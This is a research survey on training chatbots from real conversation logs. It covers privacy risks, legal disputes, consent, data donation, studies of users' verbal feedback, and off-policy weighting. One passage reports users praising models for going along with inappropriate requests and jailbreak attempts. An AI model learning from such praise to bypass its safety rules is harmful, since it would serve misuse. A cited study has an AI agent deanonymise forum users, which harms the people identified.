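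Without such identifiers, a researcher can't tell whether a service has learned one person's preferences, such as the bookkeeper's need for semicolons. The researcher can also easily mistake the arrival of new users for a change in existing ones. Hicke and Tomlinson could follow individual Copilot users through their logins and cookies. Over six months, Copilot's users as a group began to write more complex messages and attempt harder tasks, but the change within individuals was only about a third as large. Most of the shift came from new users who behaved differently from the start. Anyone who saw only the overall trend after an update might credit the update with a change that came from these new users.

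None of the published descriptions lists the serving probability, which researchers need for the standard off-policy correction. They could in principle calculate it by rerunning an open model such as Vicuna, which answered some of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, if they had the exact version, instructions and temperature. They can't do this with the closed OpenAI models behind WildChat.

Most logs also contain only one answer to each prompt, whereas conventional reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Arena and compar:IA have real pairs, but their users came to compare models. For ordinary conversations, researchers have to construct the pairs, as Shi and colleagues do, or use a method that doesn't need them.

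The models in the chat logs are often old. ShareChat ends in October 2025, and the original WildChat in April 2024. AgentLogs, which covers coding, has newer models, and the most common is Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026. Old logs show which mistakes annoyed users at the time, but not whether current models still make them.

Liu and colleagues explain in a footnote that logs from newer models weren't available and that older models were poor at using feedback. They therefore asked a stronger model to rewrite the answers that users had complained about, and trained on the rewritten answers. Because a stronger model might write a better answer anyway, they also had it answer the original questions without seeing the complaints. This design can test whether users' complaints help one model teach another, but not whether a current model would improve from complaints about its own answers.

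Finally, chat logs rarely show what happened after the conversation ended, and readers can't reliably infer it from the text. When Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether users had completed their tasks, the two agreed on only 62% of the conversations in the sample. This uncertainty about outcomes makes it hard to reward answers for solving the user's problem.

Coding logs leave out less, because the code shows what the developer kept. But SWE-chat captures sessions only when developers save their logs alongside their code, so it may miss many that they abandoned. An LLM judge gave the captured sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions missing from the dataset made up 20% of all sessions and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 59. AgentLogs avoids much of this problem by including sessions that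 crashed or whose changes the project never accepted. But an accepted pull request shows only that somebody approved the change, and a fault found months later may never be traced to the session that caused it.

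## Why do companies keep their logs private, and how else could researchers get real feedback?

A company that published its chat logs would expose private details about its users, go beyond what those users had agreed to, and give competitors training data. Companies seldom discuss these reasons in public. OpenAI gave one of the fullest explanations in a lawsuit where it had its own interests to protect.

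### Privacy and the limits of redaction

People usually cite AOL's 2006 release of search logs as the precedent. In August of that year, the internet company published about 20 million queries that more than 650,000 people had typed into its search engine over three months. AOL meant the file for researchers and replaced account names with numbers, but all of one person's queries carried the same number, and many queries contained personal details. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified one of the users. AOL took the file down within days, but people had already copied it, and copies are still online. AOL's chief technology officer resigned later that month.

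Conversations with chatbots can reveal more than search queries do, because people explain their circumstances to get a better answer. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied ChatGPT histories that people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan were paid to donate. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. The median user disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their history.

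Companies could redact logs by deleting identifying details before release, but a language model may still be able to infer personal traits from what remains. To test this, Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked a language model to guess the country, gender and age bracket of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age.

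The score for country may exaggerate the leak. The filter was designed to find statements about the person rather than place names, and anyone who writes in Portuguese is more likely to be in Brazil than in the other three countries. The model also relied on stereotypes, such as that people who discuss technical subjects are men. It misclassified half of the women as men and didn't correctly classify any user aged 45 or over.

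Identifying someone is much harder than guessing their country. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts, the researchers removed names, usernames and links, and an AI agent searched the web for someone who fitted the description. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that these users were easy targets, since people who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide.

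Their other test is closer to a release of chat logs. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews in which an AI asked 125 scientists how they use AI in their research. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The team judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly, though nobody could confirm the matches with certainty. A scientist who describes a project may lead the agent to a published paper, whereas the bookkeeper who asked for a spreadsheet formula gives it much less identifying information.

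That would change if the log contained everything the bookkeeper had asked over two years. Each extra conversation makes a person easier to identify, so the long personal histories that most public collections lack are also the riskiest to publish. A provider could release single, unlinked exchanges at lower risk.

### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

*The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduces their articles. According to OpenAI's brief to the court (2025), the publishers first asked for logs related to their own content in May 2024. OpenAI stores old conversations offline in compressed form and can't search them without decompressing them, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court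 for 120 million, and eventually agreed to 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes business and education customers, as well as developers who reach the models through their own software.

In October 2025 the publishers demanded the whole sample. OpenAI was already removing names, contact details and identifying numbers from it. OpenAI argued that this process leaves in much private information that doesn't identify anyone, such as medical details, source code or a plan for trading shares. It also cited the AOL release, and pointed out that the reporters who traced the user worked for the *Times*.

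OpenAI offered to search the sample for the publishers' text and hand over only the conversations that matched. The publishers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would be relevant in this way, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. OpenAI's proposal to search the logs instead had failed, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. Wang reasoned that even conversations unrelated to the publishers' work were relevant, because OpenAI's defence depends partly on how people use ChatGPT for other purposes. On privacy, she relied on the removal of identifying details, the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, and a protective order restricting how the parties use the data. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, finding that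 Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

In March 2026 Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop its models reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). In July the publishers asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers, who say the case concerns 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a summary judgment at the start of November.

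These orders don't give researchers access to the logs, which go only to the parties and their experts. But the case suggests a motive for secrecy that has little to do with users. If a provider published its logs, any publisher could search them for its own articles without asking a judge.

### Sharing results or synthetic conversations instead

OpenAI also offered to run classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, on the conversations that didn't contain the publishers' text. It would share the results with the publishers, but not the conversations. OpenAI had already worked this way in its own study of how people use ChatGPT. It removed identifying details from a million messages and didn't allow anyone on the research team to read them.

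This kind of analysis inside the provider's systems can show, for example, how many people ask ChatGPT about the news. But nobody can train a model on these totals, or on the usage statistics that providers already publish.

Outside researchers could ask a provider to train a model on its logs using their method and report how the model performed. They would depend on the provider to run the method properly and to publish the results even if they were unfavorable. They would probably also want the trained model, but releasing it could expose users' conversations, because models sometimes repeat passages from their training data.

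Synthetic conversations are another possibility. The provider trains a generator on its real logs and publishes what the generator writes. Because the generator could also repeat real messages, the provider needs some guarantee that it won't, and the usual choice is differential privacy. The guarantee is that adding or removing any one person's data can change the probability of any result by no more than a fixed factor, apart from a tiny allowance. In symbols, a procedure A meets it if

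Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

for every set of possible outputs O and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records. The provider chooses ε, which sets the factor, and δ, the allowance. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is almost 3,000. Two releases can therefore both count as differentially private and offer very different protection.

Yu, Kairouz and colleagues applied this idea to chatbots in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). They trained a generator on users' real requests under differential privacy, then filtered its output so that the mix of requests resembled the real one. Models trained with the synthetic requests performed about as well as models trained with the real ones. This is encouraging for researchers studying what people ask, but the synthetic data contains only requests, so it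 doesn't show how users react to answers.

User reactions are likely to be harder to replace. A synthetic complaint is useful only if it correctly describes what was wrong with the answer before it. Differential privacy also hides rare information by design. If only one person in the log noticed that a formula skips dates stored as text, a generator with a small ε must behave almost as though that person had never written, so the correction is unlikely to survive. Complaints made by thousands of people would survive much better, but the provider could find those with a simple count.

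### What users agreed to

Even without privacy risks, permission would still be an issue. Users of the large chatbots have mostly given the provider permission to train on their conversations, often by not changing a default setting. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Some kept the chats indefinitely, and four appeared to train on children's chats. These findings are tentative because the policies often left out essential information.

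A year later, in late September, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported that most major chatbots still trained on consumer conversations unless the user opted out. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) gave opt-out instructions for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI.

Anthropic moved to an opt-out model for training on consumer conversations in August 2025. Until then, it had trained on them only if the user switched the setting on, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presents the change as giving users a choice, and existing users had to choose by 8 October to keep using Claude. Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. The new terms don't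 apply to business, government or education plans, or to developers who build on Claude.

Anthropic keeps all user feedback for five years. The terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service* also allow the company to train on material that a user has given feedback about, even if that user has opted out of training. Clicking the thumbs-up could therefore make an exchange available for training. Few users are likely to know this, and some who do may avoid the rating buttons.

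All these permissions cover only the provider's own use. A user who lets Anthropic train on a conversation hasn't agreed to let strangers read it, and Anthropic tells users that it doesn't sell their data to third parties. A provider that wanted to publish its logs would have to ask again, as Ai2 did when it invited users of its research tools to opt in. Even then, users can't consent for other people mentioned in their conversations, such as customers named on a list of invoices the bookkeeper might have pasted in.

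### Asking users for their own copies

Researchers can also ask users for their logs directly. Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and ChatGPT has an export function that produces one. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 300 people this way, about half of them in the United States. They recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They paid participants $5 for the conversations, plus smaller sums for a survey and other files. The histories contain 825,672 turns, each a message and its answer.

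One of the optional files lists the answers the user rated. A donated history can therefore contain real button feedback from the commercial service, which WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M don't have.

The histories are also much fuller than those in WildChat. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users met the same activity requirements. Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with 300 of those users. The donors averaged 6.0 turns per conversation and had been active for 714 days, compared with 2.6 turns and 333 days for the WildChat users. Longer conversations give people more chances to comment on an earlier answer. WildChat users also know from the start that researchers will see what they write, so they may hold back, whereas many of the donated conversations took place long before anyone asked for them.

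Donated histories carry the same privacy problem, which seriously limits donation as a source of public data. Karnam and colleagues keep theirs on secure servers, don't share them outside the project, and will delete them within three years of the project's end, so another team that wants to test a different training method has to recruit its own donors. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) describes a partial safeguard, a script that strips names, email addresses and similar details on the donor's own computer before upload. This protects donors from the most obvious leaks, but not from the kind of guesswork that Zaman and Garimella tested.

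Only some people donate their logs, and they differ from other users. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 participants (27%) completed an earlier study and gave their ChatGPT history. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their conversations from Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, with participants who didn't. Donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. The analysis adjusted for these differences by modeling who donates, but this can correct only for differences that were measured. People with the most sensitive conversations may be the least willing to donate them, and researchers can't measure the content of conversations they don't receive.

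An export is also less complete than the provider's own log. The files that Karnam and colleagues describe include message times and the model's name, but they list no serving probability and no record of whether the user copied an answer.

In *The Future of Open Human Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2025) propose a more lasting source of feedback, a shared pool that anybody can use. They look to open-source software, citizen science and other volunteer projects for ways to sustain it. Their plan centres on specialised models that improve with feedback from their users. A group of bookkeepers, for instance, might share a spreadsheet assistant, correct its mistakes and get a better assistant in return. This gives people a longer-lasting reason to contribute than a one-off payment would. However, the assistant has to be good enough at the start that bookkeepers choose it over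 ChatGPT or Claude.

### What the logs are worth to a competitor

Competitors could use a company's published logs to learn what people ask for and where the service disappoints them. They could also train a model to imitate the service's answers. The terms of compar:IA's release prohibit using proprietary models' answers this way.

The best public evidence of how valuable such data is comes from Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of answers. A developer that supplies a model to Arena through its own servers sees every prompt visitors send to that model. Developers whose models run on others' servers have to rely on public data or request a 20% share of the data involving their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated from the number of comparisons each model took part in that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena's data and Google 19.2%,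 while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena's leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues then trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. They compared each version with Meta's similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors. An LLM judge chose the better answer to each prompt.

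| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| none | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the general knowledge score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the data helps a model do well on Arena without making it better in general.

Arena disputes much of this. It says the 112% gain comes from a fixed set of prompts with an LLM judge and no human votes, so the gain isn't evidence about the live site. Arena also says that any developer may test as many models as the site has capacity for, and that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It puts the share of open models at 40.9% and accuses the paper of leaving out open-weight models such as Llama.

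The two sides disagree less about the shares than their argument suggests. Singh and colleagues list open-weight models at 29.7% and fully open-source models separately at 8.9%. Together these make 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. A later version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, keeps the estimates of 19.2% and 20.4%, but its abstract no longer names the two companies.

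Arena's objection to the 112% figure is fair, but a gain limited to one group of users is still valuable to the company that serves them. Users ask many of the same things from one month to the next. On Arena, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025. A provider that trains on its own logs can prepare for its customers in the same way, and publishing those logs would let competitors do the same. The experiment can't show how much of the gain depended on feedback, because the models learned from samples of Arena's conversations and the researchers didn't separate the value of visitors' votes from that of the questions and answers.

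One proposed remedy is to give everyone the same data. Singh and colleagues had recommended limiting how many unreleased models a developer may test. Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, objects that developers who had already collected a lot of data would keep their lead, and suggests that Arena release all its data. He argues that any extra data a rich company gathered privately would then add little. This might well make the leaderboard fairer, but it would do less for research on ordinary use, because Arena's visitors come to compare models and their conversations would need the same protection as anybody else's.

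### Services run by researchers, and access by law

Researchers who run their own service don't need a company to release anything. WildChat, compar:IA and Ai2's research tools show that people will use such services and agree to share their data. If the researchers also host an open model, they can record the serving probability. They can also update the model and watch how the same people respond, which isn't possible with released logs or donated histories.

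Getting people to stay is difficult. About 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation, according to Karnam and colleagues, and a service can't learn much about someone who never comes back. A general chatbot from a university has to compete with products that cost billions of dollars to develop. A more realistic approach may be to build tools like Ai2's, which do one job for a particular group of people. But feedback from scientists looking for papers may not teach a model much about writing emails or fixing formulas.

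The law might also force companies to share their logs. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. OpenAI had by then reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, but the obligation begins only once the European Commission formally designates a service. The law grants access for studying systemic risks, such as threats to public health or elections, and for assessing what companies do about them. A researcher might be able to use it to study whether a chatbot harms its users, but would have a much weaker case for requesting user complaints just to train a better model.

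Two other measures require Google to share search data with competitors. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share data on queries, clicks and rankings with other search engines on fair terms, after anonymising personal data. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to settle the details, including whether companies that offer chatbots can receive the data. In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in September 2025 that Google must give qualified competitors some of its search index and its records of how users interact with results, as a remedy for its illegal monopoly in search. Google appealed in January 2026.

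Both measures are meant to help competitors rather than academics, and they cover search records, which contain clicks but no replies to a chatbot's answers. Chatbot companies may receive data under these rules, but the rules don't require them to share their own users' conversations. So far, the legal right that has given researchers ChatGPT histories is the GDPR's right of access, which lets each user request only their own data.

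## How much can be learned from what users say back?

In most public chat logs, the only feedback is what users typed in their next message. If models can learn little from those messages, publishing more logs of the same kind won't help much. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that verbal feedback is a strong signal and that the usual ways of scoring answers understate its value. Liu and colleagues found that training on such feedback helped with short questions but hurt with long ones.

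### The first results

The dispute goes back to *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024). The researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. Only nine were praise, and the rest fell into four kinds of dissatisfaction. Liu's team later adopted the same five types.

To find more feedback, the researchers gave Mixtral, an open model, the definitions of the five types and asked it to mark examples in whole conversations. Of the passages it marked, 43% matched the human labels (precision), and it found 58% of the passages that people had labeled (recall). When asked only to find text that revealed how satisfied the user was, without the definitions, the model marked 693 passages, and none matched. It often picked the user's opening request, which comes before any answer and so can't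 be feedback on one. Asking the model how confident it was didn't help, because it gave the top score to more than 96% of the passages it marked.

The method found 173,859 examples of feedback in the whole of LMSYS-Chat-1M, with about 15 complaints for every piece of praise. The researchers then trained three small models on roughly 8,000 answers that users had praised. GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred the trained models' answers to the untrained versions' in 65%, 74% and 78% of comparisons, with the highest rate for the largest model.

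Most of this improvement came from training on chat answers at all, and the users' praise added a few points at most. The untrained versions were base models, which can continue a text but haven't been tuned to hold a conversation, so almost any set of reasonable chat answers would have improved them. To check this, the researchers trained the largest model on the same number of answers picked at random from the same logs. It won 75% of its comparisons, against 78% for the model trained on praised answers. With two reward models as extra judges, the difference was four points on one and six on the other. A further round of training, which also used some of the complaints, brought the win rate to 79%.

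### What people comment on

Liu and colleagues went back to the hand-labelled conversations, in which the earlier team had marked only the messages that contained feedback. Liu's team labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. In the later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

The labels show that people who keep talking to a chatbot spend much of that time correcting it. That doesn't mean half of what people write to chatbots is feedback, because the 75 LMSYS conversations were ones in which the earlier team had already found some. The 109 conversations also contained about four labelled messages each, whereas the typical conversation in both logs ends after one answer.

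When a programmer complains to a coding agent partway through a session, the complaint is often a normal step in getting the work done. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, pushback was about equally frequent whether the agent wrote all of the code or none of it, yet an LLM judge gave 87.5% of these sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. A provider that counted every session with a complaint as a failure would therefore badly underrate its agent. These figures come from early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, and a language model assigned the labels.

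Many of the comments also contain little information. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why users give chatbots so little feedback, notes that most of the usable material in earlier work on chat logs came from short retries and terse follow-ups. Only a minority of messages contained an outright correction like the bookkeeper's.

Training a model to repeat whatever users praised would partly train it to comply with requests it should refuse. Liu and colleagues used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of requests that led to praise, requests that led to complaints and requests chosen at random. In both logs, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read some of them and found that users tended to praise the model for going along with an inappropriate request. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many users were trying to get the model to ignore its safety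 rules and used praise as encouragement.

Complaints were a more reliable signal. Liu's team checked whether users were mainly annoyed by refusals. Fewer than 3% of the answers were refusals, and the share was about the same whether or not an answer drew a complaint, so people were mostly complaining about poor answers.

Finding feedback automatically remained hard. Two of the researchers agreed well on which messages contained feedback, but GPT-4o-mini, with a longer prompt and worked examples, reached a precision of only 61% and a recall of 36% on the fully labelled conversations. Training data collected this way would miss nearly two-thirds of the feedback, and more than a third of the messages collected would not be feedback. Newer models may well do better, but both sides in the dispute used language models to pick out feedback, so some of the noise they report comes from detection errors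 rather than from the users.

### Rewritten answers against fresh ones

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of a complaint helps a model write a better answer. From each log, they took 1,000 answers that had drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each, one rewritten and one fresh. The model was given the old answer and the complaint only when rewriting. A reward model then scored both replacements, once with the complaint in its input and once without. The table shows how often the rewritten answer scored higher.

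| What the reward model saw | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| question and complaint | 48% | 44% |
| question only | 19% | 9% |

An answer that meets a wish the user expressed later will look odd to a scorer who doesn't know about the wish, which explains the low figures in the bottom row. For example, the bookkeeper's question didn't mention that this copy of Excel needs semicolons. A scorer who has read only the question would expect commas and might mark the semicolons as a mistake.

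That explanation doesn't work for the top row, where the reward model's input included the complaint. Answers written to satisfy the complaint still won slightly less than half the time. If complaints contain useful information, one would expect the rewritten answers to have a clear lead.

However, the rewriting model, GPT-4o-mini, received the old answer along with the complaint, and the old answer came from a weaker model. The rewrites may have kept that answer's structure, tone or some of its other mistakes, while the fresh answers were written from scratch. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of the complaint from the harm of starting with a bad draft.

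Liu's team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 answers of each type. They tested the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are real requests and on average more than five times as long. GPT-4 graded both tests. These are the scores after training on WildChat questions, where higher is better and the two tests use different scales:

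| Model and training | MT-Bench (short) | WildBench (long) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, before training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Vicuna, fresh answers | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Vicuna, rewritten answers | 6.86 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, before training | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Mistral, fresh answers | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Mistral, rewritten answers | 6.32 | 31.8 |

On short questions, both Vicuna and Mistral did better when trained on the rewritten answers than on fresh ones. On long questions, both did clearly worse with the rewritten answers, and Vicuna did worse than before training. Training on LMSYS questions gave similar results, except that the rewritten answers gave Mistral no advantage on short questions. Mistral improved greatly over its starting point in every condition, mostly because it was imitating a stronger model.

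The complaints were also an unreliable guide to which questions the old model answered poorly. If they had identified its weaknesses, training on new answers to the questions that drew complaints should have helped more than training on new answers to random questions. On WildBench it never did, and on MT-Bench it did for Vicuna but not for Mistral.

Liu's team suggest that the long requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely. Another cause could be that many complaints are personal. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues later had a language model sort complaints from real conversations, it judged that acting on only 47.9% of them would improve the answer for everybody who asked the same question. A human annotator agreed with 86.1% of the 165 decisions they reviewed. Liu's team didn't sort their complaints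 this way, but if theirs were similar, about half of the rewritten answers taught the models something that only one user had wanted, such as putting semicolons in every spreadsheet formula.

### The reply: blaming the judge

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend returned to the question in September 2026 with a better-controlled comparison. They had a model write two separate revisions of the same faulty answer, one with access to the user's complaint and one without, so any difference between the revisions should come from the complaint.

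They tested this on two datasets. The first contained 1,000 complaints from real conversations, after they had removed those judged to be personal. For the second, they took good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had a language model plant an error in each. The model might swap a cause with its effect, delete an essential step, substitute a wrong name or number, or reverse a piece of logic, as in the bookkeeper's formula with "<" where ">" should be. The model also wrote a short complaint about each error, in the style of a person typing quickly.

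A second language model read the complaint and each revision and decided whether the revision had dealt with it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions as an LLM judge, without seeing the complaint. The researchers paid particular attention to the decisive cases, in which only the revision written with the complaint had passed the check. In those cases, they argue, the judge has only one right choice. On the real conversations, the results were as follows:

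| | Large model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Small model (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fixed without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Problem fixed with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Decisive cases | 215 | 274 |
| Judge preferred the fixed answer | 34% | 54% |
| Judge preferred the unfixed answer | 62.8% | 40.5% |
| Tie | 3.3% | 5.5% |

The complaint helped both models a great deal, but the judge's verdicts mostly did not reflect this. In the large model's decisive cases, the judge picked the fixed answer less than half the time. If that is right, researchers who rely on LLM judges will keep concluding that feedback is useless, even when it solves many problems.

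Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two reasons for the judge's mistakes. The first is that a model revising without a complaint has nothing specific to fix, so it works more on tone, formatting and structure, and the judge rewards this polish. To test this, the researchers took revisions that still contained the planted error and revised them again, with or without the complaint. The judge preferred the version revised twice without the complaint in 57.3% of comparisons, and the version that had received the complaint in 28.9%.

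The other reason is that a model that can't find an error on its own may not recognise the correction either. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's answers, it chose the corrected one 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the same error unaided, but 72.2% of the time if it had needed the complaint. Harder questions may explain some of this gap. Still, the gap suggests that a similar model is least reliable as a judge in the cases where feedback is most valuable, which are those where the model can't find the mistake itself.

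### How far the reply holds

The results on real conversations depend on the automatic check of whether a revision fixed the problem, and that check is weak. The researchers compared its decisions with a person's using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa was 0.81 on the planted errors but 0.24 on the real conversations. An unknown share of the cases counted as decisive may therefore not be, and some of the judge's supposed mistakes may have been correct.

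The check also favours the revision written with the complaint, because it tests only whether the revision did what the complaint demanded, and the other model never saw the complaint. This does no harm when the complaint describes a planted error, since satisfying the complaint then fixes the answer. But real users can be wrong. If the bookkeeper had insisted that a correct formula was backwards, the check would have passed a model that reversed it and failed one that left it alone. A judge that preferred the correct formula would have been counted as biased. The sorting step should have removed some complaints like this, but it relies on a language model's judgement, which can also be wrong.

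The judge was also at a disadvantage because it wasn't given the complaint. Liu's reward model wasn't given it either in the test where rewritten answers won 19% and 9% of the time, which helps to explain those figures. The missing complaint explains less about the 48% and 44%, because the scorer was given the complaint in that test. A preference for polish or the bad drafts could also have played a part. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't run their judge with the complaint included, which would have shown how much of the bias came from missing information.

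The planted errors give firmer evidence. Complaints raised the large model's rate of fixing them from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the small model's by more than 30 percentage points. When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. But the two revisions differed in many other ways, and in decisive cases the judge chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time for the large model (205 cases) and 80.8% for the small model. An LLM judge can therefore miss a genuine correction in a long answer, though on this cleaner material it was right more often than wrong.

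How much the judge misses varies widely from model to model. In a smaller trial with another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the judge's bias almost disappeared, and it picked the corrected answer in 95.2% of the decisive cases. The researchers still describe the trial as consistent with their other results, and the complaints did help, raising the share of errors fixed from 48.5% to 54.7%.

The planted errors also provide an estimate of how much a terse complaint helps. The small model's success rate rose by about 32 points when the complaint included how to fix the error, by 17 when it included only what was wrong, and by 10 when it was just "Wrong." or "Nope." Even a bare complaint signals that the answer needs another look, which is about as much information as a thumbs-down would give. But all of these complaints were correct because the researchers had planted the errors. In real logs, some terse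 complaints are mistaken and others aren't about the answer at all.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' reply leaves one part of Liu's case unanswered because they did no training. They expect their findings to carry over to training but didn't test this. Correcting an answer within a conversation, after the user complains, is also easier than answering the next person's question correctly the first time.

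A biased judge also doesn't easily explain Liu's training results. GPT-4 graded the short and long questions with the same instructions, and it rated the models trained on rewritten answers higher on the short ones. A general bias against corrected answers should have lowered both scores. The bias might be stronger for long answers, which leave more room for polish, but nobody has shown this.

The two sides' findings are therefore compatible. Don-Yehiya and colleagues have shown that an accurate complaint helps a model repair an answer, and that an LLM judge that hasn't read the complaint is unreliable at assessing the repair. Liu and colleagues have shown that training on repaired answers, with personal requests left in, can make a model worse at long and carefully specified tasks. The obvious next experiment is to train one model on complaints that apply to everyone and another on fresh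 answers to the same questions, then grade both on tasks where something other than a language model decides what is correct. A set of tests could do this for programming, but for most other requests users would have to judge the answers, which again requires a live service.

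## How can a model be trained on logged conversations?

Almost every answer in the public logs came from a different model than the one a researcher wants to improve. WildChat, for example, records how people reacted to answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A newer model might never write those answers, and researchers can't tell from the log how people would have reacted to the newer model's answers.

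### Correcting for the old model

The standard correction, as in the translation research, weights each logged answer by its probability under the new model divided by its serving probability. For a language model, this weight is a product of one ratio per token:

W = π(y | x) / μ(y | x) = Πᵢ π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) / μ(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

Here π is the new model, μ is the old one, x is the conversation so far, yᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the answer's tokens before it.

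Suppose the new model gives each token a probability of 0.6 where the old one gave 0.5. Each ratio is 1.2, so the weight, which is the product of the ratios, is 1.73 after 3 tokens and about 5.7 × 10²³ after 300. If the new model gave each token 0.4 instead, the weight after 300 tokens would be about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. In a batch with one 300-token answer of each kind, the second would have almost no influence on training, even though the models differ only modestly at each token.

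The correction is right on average, but reaching that average can take far too many samples to be practical. *VESPO* (2026), which proposes a gentler form of weighting, notes that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with answer length. In practice, a few answers with huge weights dominate each update, so a large batch carries only as much information as a small one, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) explains.

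Engineers therefore accept some bias in return for stability. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) compares several compromises. One popular method weights each token by its own ratio alone, which keeps the weights small but ignores whether the new model would have reached that point in the answer. The method the paper recommends multiplies the ratios up to the current token and leaves out the later ones. This removes unnecessary noise from the early tokens, but the last token of the 300-token answer would still have a weight of 5.7 × 10²³. Another method, GSPO, takes the geometric mean of the ratios. It would give the 3-token and 300-token answers the same weight, 1.2, although their true weights differ enormously.

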